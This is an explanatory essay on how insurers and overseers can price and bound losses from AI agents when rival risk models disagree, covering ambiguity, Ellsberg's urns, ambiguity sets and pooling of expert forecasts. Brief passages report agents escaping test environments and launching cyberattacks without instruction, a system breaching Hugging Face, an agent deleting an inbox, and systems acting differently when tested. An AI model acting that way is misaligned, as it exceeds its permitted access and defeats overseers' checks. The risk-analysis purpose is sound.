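# How to price and bound AI risks when nobody agrees on the model

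## What it means to disagree about the model

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that takes an instruction in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no human supervision. Agents place orders, move money and change software. An insurer that covers a firm's agents has to quote a price before it knows whether they will do any damage. An overseer (a regulator, a company's board, a safety team at an AI developer) has to decide which actions the agents may take on their own and which need a human's approval. Neither the insurer nor the overseer knows how likely the agents are to fail badly within some period, or how large the loss would be if they did.

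For house fires or car accidents, decades of claims supply that probability. Nobody has such a record for AI agents, and careful people working from different assumptions can reach probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred (expert estimates of an AI catastrophe vary even more). Insurers carry the risk anyway. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude AI and whose price therefore takes no account of it. Trout's firm insures AI agents and stands to gain from closing that gap. Some insurers have responded by backing away from the risk. A standard form issued in January 2026 lets them exclude certain injuries and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI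 liability as agent risks multiply*). The head of the insurance broker Marsh thinks broad exclusions would create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to an October report (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

The argument over policy wording rests on an older problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Several hypotheses about the losses are credible, each with its own probabilities, and somebody has to act before anyone knows which is right. From here on, "model" means one of these hypotheses, and "AI system" means the thing that runs the agents.

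### Expected loss, premium and credence

Suppose a house worth $200,000 has a 1-in-500 chance of burning down this year. Its expected loss is the probability times the size of the loss, 1/500 × $200,000, or $400. If there are several possible losses, the expected loss is the sum of these products. Any one house loses either nothing or $200,000, but an insurer with 10,000 such houses expects 20 fires a year, and if the fires start independently, the actual number will fall between 11 and 29 in more than nineteen years out of twenty. To set the premium, which the customer pays in advance for the insurer's promise to cover the loss, the insurer starts with the expected loss and adds its expenses, a profit and the cost of holding capital against bad years.

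A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in a hypothesis would consider about $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the hypothesis is true. In 1926, Frank Ramsey worked out how to infer such numbers from a person's choices. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes this as the earliest attempt of its kind. Disagreement about the model involves two sets of numbers, the probability of failure under each model and the credence in each model. The credences add up to 1 if exactly one model on the list is right.

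### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

The word "uncertainty" covers several conditions that call for different remedies. The economists Hansen and Sargent distinguish three in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*. Risk means the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known, as with a draw from an urn that holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Ambiguity means not knowing how much weight to give each of several models, as with an urn that holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, where each possible mix is a model. Misspecification means the models themselves may be wrong in ways nobody has written down, as when the urn turns out to contain a green ball or somebody refills it between draws.

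In the published version of the paper, Hansen and Sargent complain that earlier theory did not sharply separate doubt about the weights from doubt about the models. More thought about the weights can reduce ambiguity, but it does nothing about a kind of loss that is missing from every model on the list. Every model simplifies, so every model is wrong somewhere. The statistician George Box wrote that it is "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad," and here the tigers are the errors large enough to change the decision.

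Economists often trace the distinction between risk and uncertainty to Frank Knight's work of 1921. Knight thought that people facing uncertainty still form probability estimates and act on them much as they would on any other odds. As Machina and Siniscalchi explain it, he thought insurers could cover a risk because others can measure it independently, but could not cover an uncertainty because others have no way to check a private estimate. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL all sell policies against AI-specific losses, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), so they must have some basis for their prices, even though Knight's view implies that nobody should be able to buy cover for AI agents.

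### Ellsberg's urns

One way to handle ambiguity is to turn it into risk by weighing the possible mixes to get a single probability of red. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions behaves as if she had done this. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described choices that many reasonable people make but that no single probability can explain.

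Of the two urns above, the known one holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the unknown one holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A ticket pays $100 if a ball of a named colour is drawn. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they would rather draw from the known urn either way. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies that red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn, and the same reasoning applies to black. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are below one half.

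Ellsberg's more famous example uses only one urn, with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People offered A or B typically take A, and people offered C or D typically take D. Let p be the probability of black. Choosing A over B requires p < 1/3, and choosing D over C requires 1 − p < 2/3, or p > 1/3, so no value of p fits both choices. A dislike of gambling doesn't explain the pattern, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, which makes the better bet the one more likely to pay. In both cases, people take the bet whose odds they know.

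The pattern violates Savage's "sure-thing principle", under which a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, while C and D both pay $100 on it. Changing that shared payoff flips the preference because adding a prize on yellow turns a bet on an unknown number of black balls into a bet on a known total of 60 balls. Ellsberg thought that people who choose this way act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest, without actually expecting the worst.

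Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that these preferences are a mistake. Somebody who prefers A to B and D to C should also prefer a coin toss between A and D to a coin toss between B and C. But the two tosses are identical gambles, because exactly one bet in each pair wins whatever the colour of the ball, so each toss gives an even chance of $100. Machina and Siniscalchi record a 1963 reply by Brewer that the comparison applies only to a bettor who is free to take either side. This seems the right reply for insurance. An insurer loses money if the agents fail and ordinarily cannot hold the opposite bet, so it cannot cancel the ambiguity by tossing a coin, and neither can an overseer.

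Experiments have mostly confirmed Ellsberg's pattern, and not only among students. In studies that Machina and Siniscalchi review, professional actuaries and experienced underwriters showed the same aversion to ambiguity in hypothetical insurance decisions. Among both buyers and sellers, the aversion was strong for unlikely losses and weakened as losses became more probable. This is a problem for insuring AI, because the losses that worry people most are unlikely ones. But the aversion shrank considerably, without disappearing, when people priced each bet separately instead of comparing two side by side. Underwriters often quote for one risk at a time, so side-by-side choices may overstate how much ambiguity affects their prices. These experiments also can't settle whether an insurer should charge for ambiguity.

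### Why the failures of AI agents are ambiguous

In a 2026 survey that Rosanes cites, one in five insurance professionals had clients who had already suffered losses from AI. But the record is short, and forecasters can draw opposite conclusions from it, depending on whether they extend the falling rate of incidents or the growing severity of the worst ones. Trout and colleagues built an index of incidents and an index of usage from public data for 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80%. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too little time to support strong conclusions. They also find that the worst cases are becoming more severe. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy; in 2025 a solar company sued Google over false statements in Google's AI search results, alleging that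 they had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

Near misses are even harder to count. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents escaped controlled test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without direct human instruction. No damage was reported, so these episodes would not appear in a claims file, but someone estimating next year's losses might reasonably treat them as the most important evidence available. The cause of a loss may also be unclear even when the damage is obvious. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li cites the open-source agent OpenClaw, which deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Reconstructing what the agent did and why was not straightforward, because the logs were thin and an agent's behaviour can vary from one run to the next.

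Insurers disagree even about which older claims record to use for AI. QBE's global head of cyber told reporters that the company treats AI as amplifying existing cyber risk, which suggests scaling up the cyber claims record. Trout and colleagues, several of them QBE staff, argue that AI agents are more than an additional cyber risk because a plain-language message can hijack an agent's behaviour and an update can change every copy at once, which does not happen to a human workforce. Anyone who accepts that argument would give the cyber record much less weight. More calculation will not settle this disagreement, because it is about which model to use.

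Time helps less than it normally would because the agents being observed keep changing. According to figures in Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete unaided doubles about every four months. At that rate, it increases eightfold between when an insurer prices a one-year policy and when the policy comes up for renewal. Policyholders also change their deployments in the meantime. By the time a year's claims are in, many firms have already replaced the agents involved.

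An insurer also cannot count on losses averaging out across many policyholders. Three providers supply the AI systems for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one provider's system can cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) checks the failure of such a shared system against the usual criteria for an insurable risk. The event is random enough, and providers' published incident reports give a partial, if sparse, basis for estimating its probability. But the losses are not independent, because the failure affects every customer of the system, and a premium high enough to cover the worst joint loss would be more than any buyer would plausibly pay. Sharing a system also means that a year with few claims provides less evidence. Such a year provides something like 10,000 observations across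 10,000 houses, but across 10,000 firms whose agents run on one AI system, it may provide little more than a single observation of whether that system has a serious defect.

### The fleet example

The following example uses invented numbers. A firm runs a fleet of AI agents for one year. The fleet may suffer at most one serious failure in that year, which would cost $100 million. Three models differ only in the probability of that failure: 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Someone might reach the low figure by extending the falling rate of incidents per use, the middle one by scaling up cyber claims, and the high one by treating the escapes from test environments as a warning. After hearing all three, the insurer and the overseer both assign the models credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order.

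As a safeguard, a human could approve every consequential action. This would cost $2 million a year and cut the probability of failure by 90% under every model.

| Model | Yearly probability of failure | Credence | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with it, plus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 0.6 | $0.1 million | $2.01 million |
| Middle | 1% | 0.3 | $1 million | $2.1 million |
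| High | 10% | 0.1 | $10 million | $3 million |

The insurer has to decide what premium to charge for covering the $100 million, and the overseer has to decide whether to require the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having under the high model, but it costs more than it saves under either of the others. A year without a failure would not settle which model is right, since that is the likely result under all three. Both decisions therefore depend on how much a credence of 0.1 in the high model should count, and decision theorists have proposed several rules for deciding this.

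Model averaging weights each model's probability by the credence in that model and uses the resulting single probability to choose an action. The worst-case rule evaluates each action under the model least favourable to it and selects the action with the best result. Alpha-maxmin is less strict, scoring each action by a weighted average of its results under the worst and best models, with a pessimism weight setting the proportions. Smooth ambiguity aversion uses every model and its credence, but gives the bad models more influence than their credence alone would. Minimax regret measures how far each action falls short of the best available one under each model and selects the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

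## Listing the rival models and deciding which ones count

All of these rules start from a list of models, called the ambiguity set, but they don't specify which models the insurer or the overseer should include. That choice can settle the decision before anyone picks a rule. If somebody had left the high model out of the fleet example, the safeguard would cost more than it saves under both remaining models, and every rule would lead to rejecting it.

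An analyst building the set of rival models first defines the event, period and size of loss that every model must describe. She then collects models from different kinds of evidence, converts them to that common form and merges any that rest on the same data and assumptions. She drops those that fit the data too badly, for example by applying a plausibility cutoff, and decides how much allowance to make for models that nobody has proposed.

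A model belongs on the list if it could change the decision. In the fleet example, the safeguard removes 90% of the expected loss, so it is worth its $2 million cost once the probability of failure exceeds about 2.2%. The overseer needs to know whether any credible model puts the probability above that figure, and gains little from telling 0.1% apart from 1%. The insurer does need that distinction, because the expected loss is ten times higher at 1%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, notes that two models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still rank the available safeguards in the same order, and that for some decisions the ranking is enough.

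### What each kind of evidence can estimate

Incident records are the only direct evidence of how often agents fail and what the failures cost. Jackson and colleagues note that developers publicise good results more readily than failures, that sources differ widely on the damage, and that it is often hard to divide the blame for an incident between the AI system and the people using it. Someone also has to decide which incidents belong in the record. In July 2026, an OpenAI system broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The fleet's high model depends on counting such escapes.

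Performance tests can show whether an AI system is able to do something. They do not measure how often that ability will lead to harm in use, or how costly the harm will be, so turning a test score into a probability of loss requires another model. Scores also lose their value when most systems reach the maximum, when developers train for the test, or when a system behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

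In red-teaming, people attack an AI system to find out how to make it fail. A successful attack proves that a path to failure exists, but a failed one teaches them much less, because the result covers only the attacks this team thought of, against this version of the system. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2024 RAND exercise in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have arrived at a deadlier weapon or found other uses for the model, which the exercise could not show.

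Analogies supply numbers when there is little direct data. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) pairs each of six AI risks with a historical precedent and discusses how the two differ. These differences are useful for pricing because each one is a reason to move away from the borrowed number. Nuclear engineering is a weaker analogy than it may seem, because its engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor may fail, and nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system.

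Analysts can still borrow the engineers' method, which breaks a rare accident into steps that are easier to estimate. Suppose a serious failure of the fleet requires an agent to attempt a harmful transaction, the monitoring software to miss it, and the staff to notice too late to reverse it. If each step has a 10% chance and the steps are independent, the probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If a single weakness causes all three, it is 10%. These are the fleet's low and high models, which differ here only in their assumption about dependence. Most current risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack tends to be good at the others. Estimating the dependence is laborious, however, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

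A written scenario traces a path from a source of danger to the harm. In one of Chin's scenarios, the hazard is an AI system with knowledge of biological weapons, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass casualties. Such a scenario shows where a safeguard could interrupt the path, but it contains no probabilities, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Adding up the losses from many scenarios understates the risk, because the total leaves out every scenario that nobody wrote. Workshop participants suspected that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk for this reason. A lower bound may be good enough for comparing safeguards, but it is a poor basis for setting a limit.

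### How far the experts disagree

Experts can estimate quantities that no record or test covers, though they need some data to start from. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first studies the evidence alone and writes an estimate, with reasons, for every parameter. The organisers then lead a discussion of the largest disagreements. Afterwards, each expert submits revised estimates, and the organisers combine them.

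Mistakes still get through. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one expert apparently overlooked the baseline figure and gave an estimate three times lower, and another gave identical answers for easy and hard tasks. The experts also disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, are not capped at 1. But the disagreement about quantities still suggests that the fleet example, which fixes the loss at $100 million, leaves out much of the disagreement an insurer would face.

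No panel appears to have estimated how often a company's agents cause ordinary insured losses. The nearest figures concern cybercrime and come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 1,022 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers from the ninth wave (May and June 2026). Some of its questions describe a world of slow AI progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a world of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

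Two other projects asked only about societal harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, they showed the experts one another's answers and reasons. An earlier project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about how dangerous AI is.

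| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 (2025: $21 billion) | $46 billion with slow progress, $70 billion with rapid progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid progress |
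| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | Mean 21.5%, or 12% with pragmatic safeguards |
| *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% in the concerned group, 0.12% in the sceptical group |

The two cybercrime forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.5. They include a lot of fraud unrelated to agents, so an insurer can use them only as a rough guide to how fast ordinary losses might grow. The same experts' median forecasts for a catastrophe by 2030 differ by a factor of 12 between slow and rapid progress.

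Differing definitions explain part of the spread in the table. A $100 billion loss is enough to count as catastrophic in Saeri and colleagues' survey, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a global catastrophe requires hundreds of millions of deaths. But both sides of the adversarial collaboration answered the same question and still ended up about 170-fold apart. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, so haste is not a good explanation for the gap.

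Saeri and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5%. The interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the panel's average, not how closely the experts agreed. They disagreed most about how probable catastrophe was. Some had volunteered for the survey, and each rated only the risks within their own expertise, both of which may have raised the average. An analyst who enters 21.5% as a single model has averaged the experts' views without choosing a rule for combining them. It would be better to enter at least one model for the worried experts and one for the sceptical ones.

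Every figure should also appear with its date and the question it answers. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out in a comment that the Forecasting Research Institute had reported 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey question was actually what share of panellists would later say that the rapid scenario best matched the world, and the institute corrected its wording. Dates matter because forecasts of AI progress go out of date quickly. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI systems to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, up from 1.5 hours. If task length doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, that growth takes about ten months.

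Simulating experts with language models would make such surveys cheaper to repeat. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because the tool estimating the risk is the same kind of system as those being assessed.

### A list or a neighbourhood

After gathering the evidence, the analyst can define the ambiguity set in two ways. The first is to list a finite number of named models, as the fleet does. Each entry then comes with an explanation that somebody can challenge, but the fleet's list contains nothing between 1% and 10%, and there is no good reason to rule out 4%. The second is to pick one reference model and include every probability distribution within a chosen distance of it, called the radius.

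A common measure of distance is relative entropy. For an event that either happens or doesn't, with probability p under the reference model and q under a rival, it is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from it. It also measures how quickly the two can be told apart from data. If the rival is right, each independent year of data adds D, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. With the fleet's middle model as the reference (p = 1%) and the high model as the rival (q = 10%), D is 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99), or about 0.144. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 requires adding ln 20, or about 3, which would take one fleet roughly 21 years.

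The table shows the highest probability of failure that each radius admits around the middle model.

| Radius (relative entropy) | Highest admissible probability | Expected loss at that probability, without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $1 million |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | $2.7 million |
| 0.05 | 5.5% | $5.5 million |
| 0.144 | 10% | $10 million |
| 0.5 | 22% | $22 million |

The safeguard is worth its cost when the probability is above 2.2%, and a radius of just 0.0056 is enough to include that probability in the set. An overseer who plans for the worst model in the set would in effect decide whether to require the safeguard by choosing the radius.

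If the reference model gives an outcome zero probability, so does every model within any finite relative-entropy radius. For example, if the fleet loses either nothing or $100 million in the reference model, no finite radius admits a loss of $500 million. Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For money losses, its unit is dollars. Moving one percentage point of probability from no loss to a $100 million loss is a distance of 0.01 × $100 million, or $1 million, so a radius of $1 million raises the highest admissible probability of that loss from the reference model's 1% to 2%. The same radius could instead admit a 0.2% chance of a $500 million loss. The highest expected loss in the set is the reference model's expected loss plus the radius, which makes the radius easy to explain to a board.

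When the reference model comes from counting failures, the data can justify a radius. Suppose insurers had observed ten serious failures in 1,000 independent fleet-years. The models that a standard statistical test would not reject at the 95% level then lie within a relative entropy of about 1.92/1,000, or 0.002, of the reference model. The highest failure probability among them is about 1.7%, which is below the 2.2% threshold, so the overseer could do without the safeguard under every model in the set. But if the fleets all run on a few shared AI systems, the 1,000 fleet-years might contain no more information than ten independent ones. The radius would then be about 0.19 and the highest probability about 12%, though the formula is unreliable with so little data.

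Even a good count covers only the agents that insurers have observed. An analyst can only guess how far next year's agents will differ from them, and if she widens the radius to allow for the difference, she should say that she is guessing. She can at least base the guess on an argument, by making the radius just large enough to include a named model that somebody credible defends. For example, a radius of 0.144 includes the fleet's high model and every model between it and the middle one.

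### Separating the story from the price

Neither kind of set helps with a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation*, a proposal by Carpenter and colleagues, aims to find more of these catastrophes in advance and price them without exaggeration. It builds on a terrorism insurance exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, one group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. An agency would add these estimates to those for events that have already occurred, publish the result and commission the next scenario.

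Their mathematical model sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined, which "God alone knows". Events of each type occur at random, on average λ times a year, and cause an average loss of ξ. The expected yearly loss from each type is therefore λ × ξ, and the total risk is the sum over all types. The full version, a Lévy process, also includes gradual losses, which the procedure ignores. Each round of speculation moves a type of event from the unimagined class to the imagined one.

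Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies on the historical record and notices an imagined type of event only with probability π. Her estimate is off, on average, by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ,

added up over all the imagined types. Take a scenario with a rate of once in 100 years and a loss of $100 million, and suppose she has a 30% chance of thinking of it unaided. Her estimate is then too low by 0.7 × 0.01 × $100 million, or $0.7 million a year.

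This result follows almost directly from the definitions, because leaving out some of the losses makes the total too small. It also measures her error against the underwriters' estimates, which may be wrong. The model allows for errors in those estimates but assumes that they average out to zero. That assumption would fail if the underwriters shared a tendency to guess too high, and there are no insurance claims to correct their estimates.

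The stronger argument for the proposal is that it separates writing scenarios from rating them. Someone who has spent weeks on a scenario has a reason to think it likely. An underwriter who didn't write it can accept that it is possible and still give it a very low rate. In the model, this separation corrects inflated fears if underwriters become sufficiently more sceptical as the imagined disaster gets larger. It seems plausible that professionals would, but this is an assumption.

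The speculation should continue as long as another round costs less than the value of the better estimates, new ideas for safeguards and options it opens up. This rule is hard to apply because the value of the next round depends on a catastrophe nobody has yet imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. The model treats events as independent, whereas real attacks tend to cluster after someone finds a new weakness. Scenario writers favour events like those they already know. A misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions its overseers had not imagined. This is a reason to keep some scenarios secret, although secrecy makes it harder for different groups to pool what they have learned.

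The procedure also combines the underwriters' answers into a single estimate. For an ambiguity set, it would be better to keep them separate, because three underwriters who give rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% have supplied three models. The unimagined class remains whatever they answer, and the procedure does not estimate its size.

### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

An analyst who worries about missing something still has to exclude some models, because otherwise evidence cannot change the answer. If the fleet's set contained every probability from 0 to 1, an insurer planning for the worst model would charge the full $100 million, and an overseer doing the same would pay up to $90 million for the safeguard, whatever the evidence showed. The analyst would also give the same advice about a fleet that orders stationery as about one that controls a power grid.

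The opposite error is to omit the true model. If the high model is right but the overseer never considered it, going without the safeguard costs an expected $7 million a year. Requiring the safeguard when the low model is right wastes $1.9 million. With these numbers, including a doubtful model is better than missing a true one, but the overseer can only include models that somebody has thought of.

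Decision theorists call the remaining problem unawareness. A person who is unaware of a model has not conceived of it, so she cannot give it any credence, even zero. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998 that the standard way of describing knowledge, which uses a fixed list of possible states of the world, cannot represent unawareness. The usual rule for learning from evidence only shifts credence among the models already under consideration, so a missing model gains none, however well it would have fitted the data.

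Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 for revising credences when a new possibility is discovered. Credences in the old possibilities shrink to make room for the new one but keep the same ratios to one another. If the overseer discovers a fourth model of the fleet and gives it a credence of 0.2, the other three fall from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. The rule does not determine how much credence the new model should get. It also works poorly when the discovery is evidence about the old models. For instance, learning that all the agents share a hidden defect should lower credence in the low model more than in the high one.

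An analyst can reserve some credence for "something else" before she knows what it is, and the incident record can provide a rough number. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If six of 40 recorded agent failures were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 15%. This estimate doesn't include how much the new failure would cost, and it assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones. Agents that change several times during a policy year will probably produce new kinds of failure more often than estimated.

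## Averaging the models

Model averaging combines the listed models into one probability of failure and uses it as if everyone had agreed on it. Statisticians call the full procedure Bayesian model averaging, and insurers do something similar when they blend the outputs of several hurricane models.

### From credences to a decision

The analyst begins with a credence in each model. When evidence arrives, she multiplies each credence by the probability that the model gave to that evidence (its likelihood) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. She then weights each model's probability of failure by its updated credence and adds up the products. With credences w and failure probabilities p, the pooled probability for three models is

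P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃.

The last step is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the ordinary rule for choosing under risk. Utility measures how good or bad an outcome is for whoever is choosing. If a $100 million loss is 100 times as bad as a $1 million loss, maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected cost.

For the fleet, the pooled probability is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.36%, which makes the expected loss $1.36 million. The safeguard would reduce that loss by 90%, or $1.22 million, but it costs $2 million, so an overseer who averages the models would decide against it.

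The high model has only a tenth of the credence, but it contributes 1 of the 1.36 percentage points, about 74% of the average. The low model contributes about 4% of the average, despite having six-tenths of the credence. If the overseer had left out the high model, the pooled probability would have been 0.4%.

The 74% is also what the credence in the high model would be after a serious failure. The pooled probability for the following year would then be 7.6%, well above the 2.2% at which the safeguard pays for itself. A year without a serious failure would lower the pooled probability only slightly, to 1.27%.

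An overseer who averages the models can still give extra weight to large losses. If the failure would bankrupt the firm, she can count it as worse than 100 separate losses of $1 million. At a probability of 1.36%, the safeguard becomes worthwhile once she counts the failure as being as bad as about $163 million of small losses. But she would make the same adjustment for any $100 million loss, whether or not anyone disputed its probability.

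### Savage's case for a single probability

Given the credences, the average follows from the rules of probability. If exactly one model is right, the chance of failure is the sum, over the models, of the chance that the model is right and the fleet fails. Explaining why anyone should have such credences is harder. Savage derives them from choices.

He assumed that a person can rank any two options and that her rankings contain no cycles. He added the sure-thing principle, which he illustrated with a businessman considering buying a property before an election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Similarly, an overseer who would require human approval whether or not the agents share a hidden defect can require it without first finding out whether they do. The principle includes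 the rule about shared payoffs that Ellsberg's bettors break.

Savage's other main assumptions are that the value of an outcome does not depend on the circumstances that produce it, and that which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. Together with the sure-thing principle and some technical conditions, these imply that she acts as if she assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility. The sure-thing principle is central because it allows her to value the outcome in each possible circumstance separately and add up the results. The assumption about bets then makes the weights in that sum behave like probabilities.

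Defenders of Savage think Ellsberg's bettors make a mistake, partly because people who break the sure-thing principle may make plans they later refuse to carry out. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, agree with those who see nothing irrational in breaking Savage's axioms when uncertainty is deep.

Savage's argument supports using a single probability, but even for someone who accepts every axiom, it gives no reason to think that 1.36% is the right one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, points out that Savage's probabilities are constructed from a pattern of hypothetical choices and need not correspond to anything in the world. An overseer who always acted as if their credence in the high model were one in a million could satisfy all the axioms.

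### Pooling models and pooling opinions

The weighted sum is called linear pooling. The main alternative, logarithmic (or geometric) pooling, raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them. For the fleet, 0.001^0.6 × 0.01^0.3 × 0.1^0.1 is about 0.316%. The same calculation for "no failure" gives 98.6%, and rescaling the two to add up to 100% gives a failure probability of about 0.32%. The expected loss is then $0.32 million, less than a quarter of the linear result.

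Logarithmic pooling in effect averages orders of magnitude, which makes it sensitive to very small probabilities. If the low model's probability fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, the linear pool would barely change, from 1.36% to 1.30%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.32% to about 0.005%. If any model with a positive weight gave a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero too.

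In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) explain the arguments for each method when a group has to settle on one opinion. With more than two possible states of the world, linear pooling is the only method that meets two requirements. The group's probability for an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and if all the members hold the same opinions, the group must adopt them. The first requirement prevents a chairperson from shifting the group's view of one event by adding others to the agenda. They conclude that linear pooling can be a fair way to represent a group, but that it makes poor use of the evidence behind the members' opinions.

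One problem with linear averaging is that the result can depend on whether the analyst updates or averages first. Suppose the fleet's monitoring software raises an alarm that is twice as likely when a failure is coming. If she updates each probability and then averages them with the old weights, she gets 2.53%. If she averages first and then updates, she gets 2.68%. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.64% in either order. Bayesian model averaging also avoids the problem, because the alarm changes the weights, which are her credences in the models. With the new weights, the linear average is 2.68% in either order.

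The choice therefore depends on what the weights mean. If they are the chances that each model is right, and exactly one is right, linear pooling is correct. If those chances are accurate, an insurer that charged the logarithmic result of $0.32 million would lose about $1 million per fleet on average. If the weights instead measure how much to trust several people who have all studied the same evidence, logarithmic pooling is easier to justify. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets it as averaging the evidence behind the experts' opinions. Baccelli and Stewart show in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that it matches full Bayesian reasoning under some conditions, but they call those conditions restrictive.

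Neither average works well when each expert has private evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each then makes an independent discovery that raises her estimate to 10%. Both averages give 10%, but someone who knew of both discoveries should estimate 55%. For such cases, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them.

The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling matters for the adversarial collaboration on existential risk, where the two groups gave probabilities of 20% and 0.12%. With equal weights, the linear pool is about 10% and the logarithmic pool about 1.7%. The groups still disagreed after long discussion, which suggests that they hold rival models of how AI will develop. If they do, 10% is the better summary.

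### Where the credences come from

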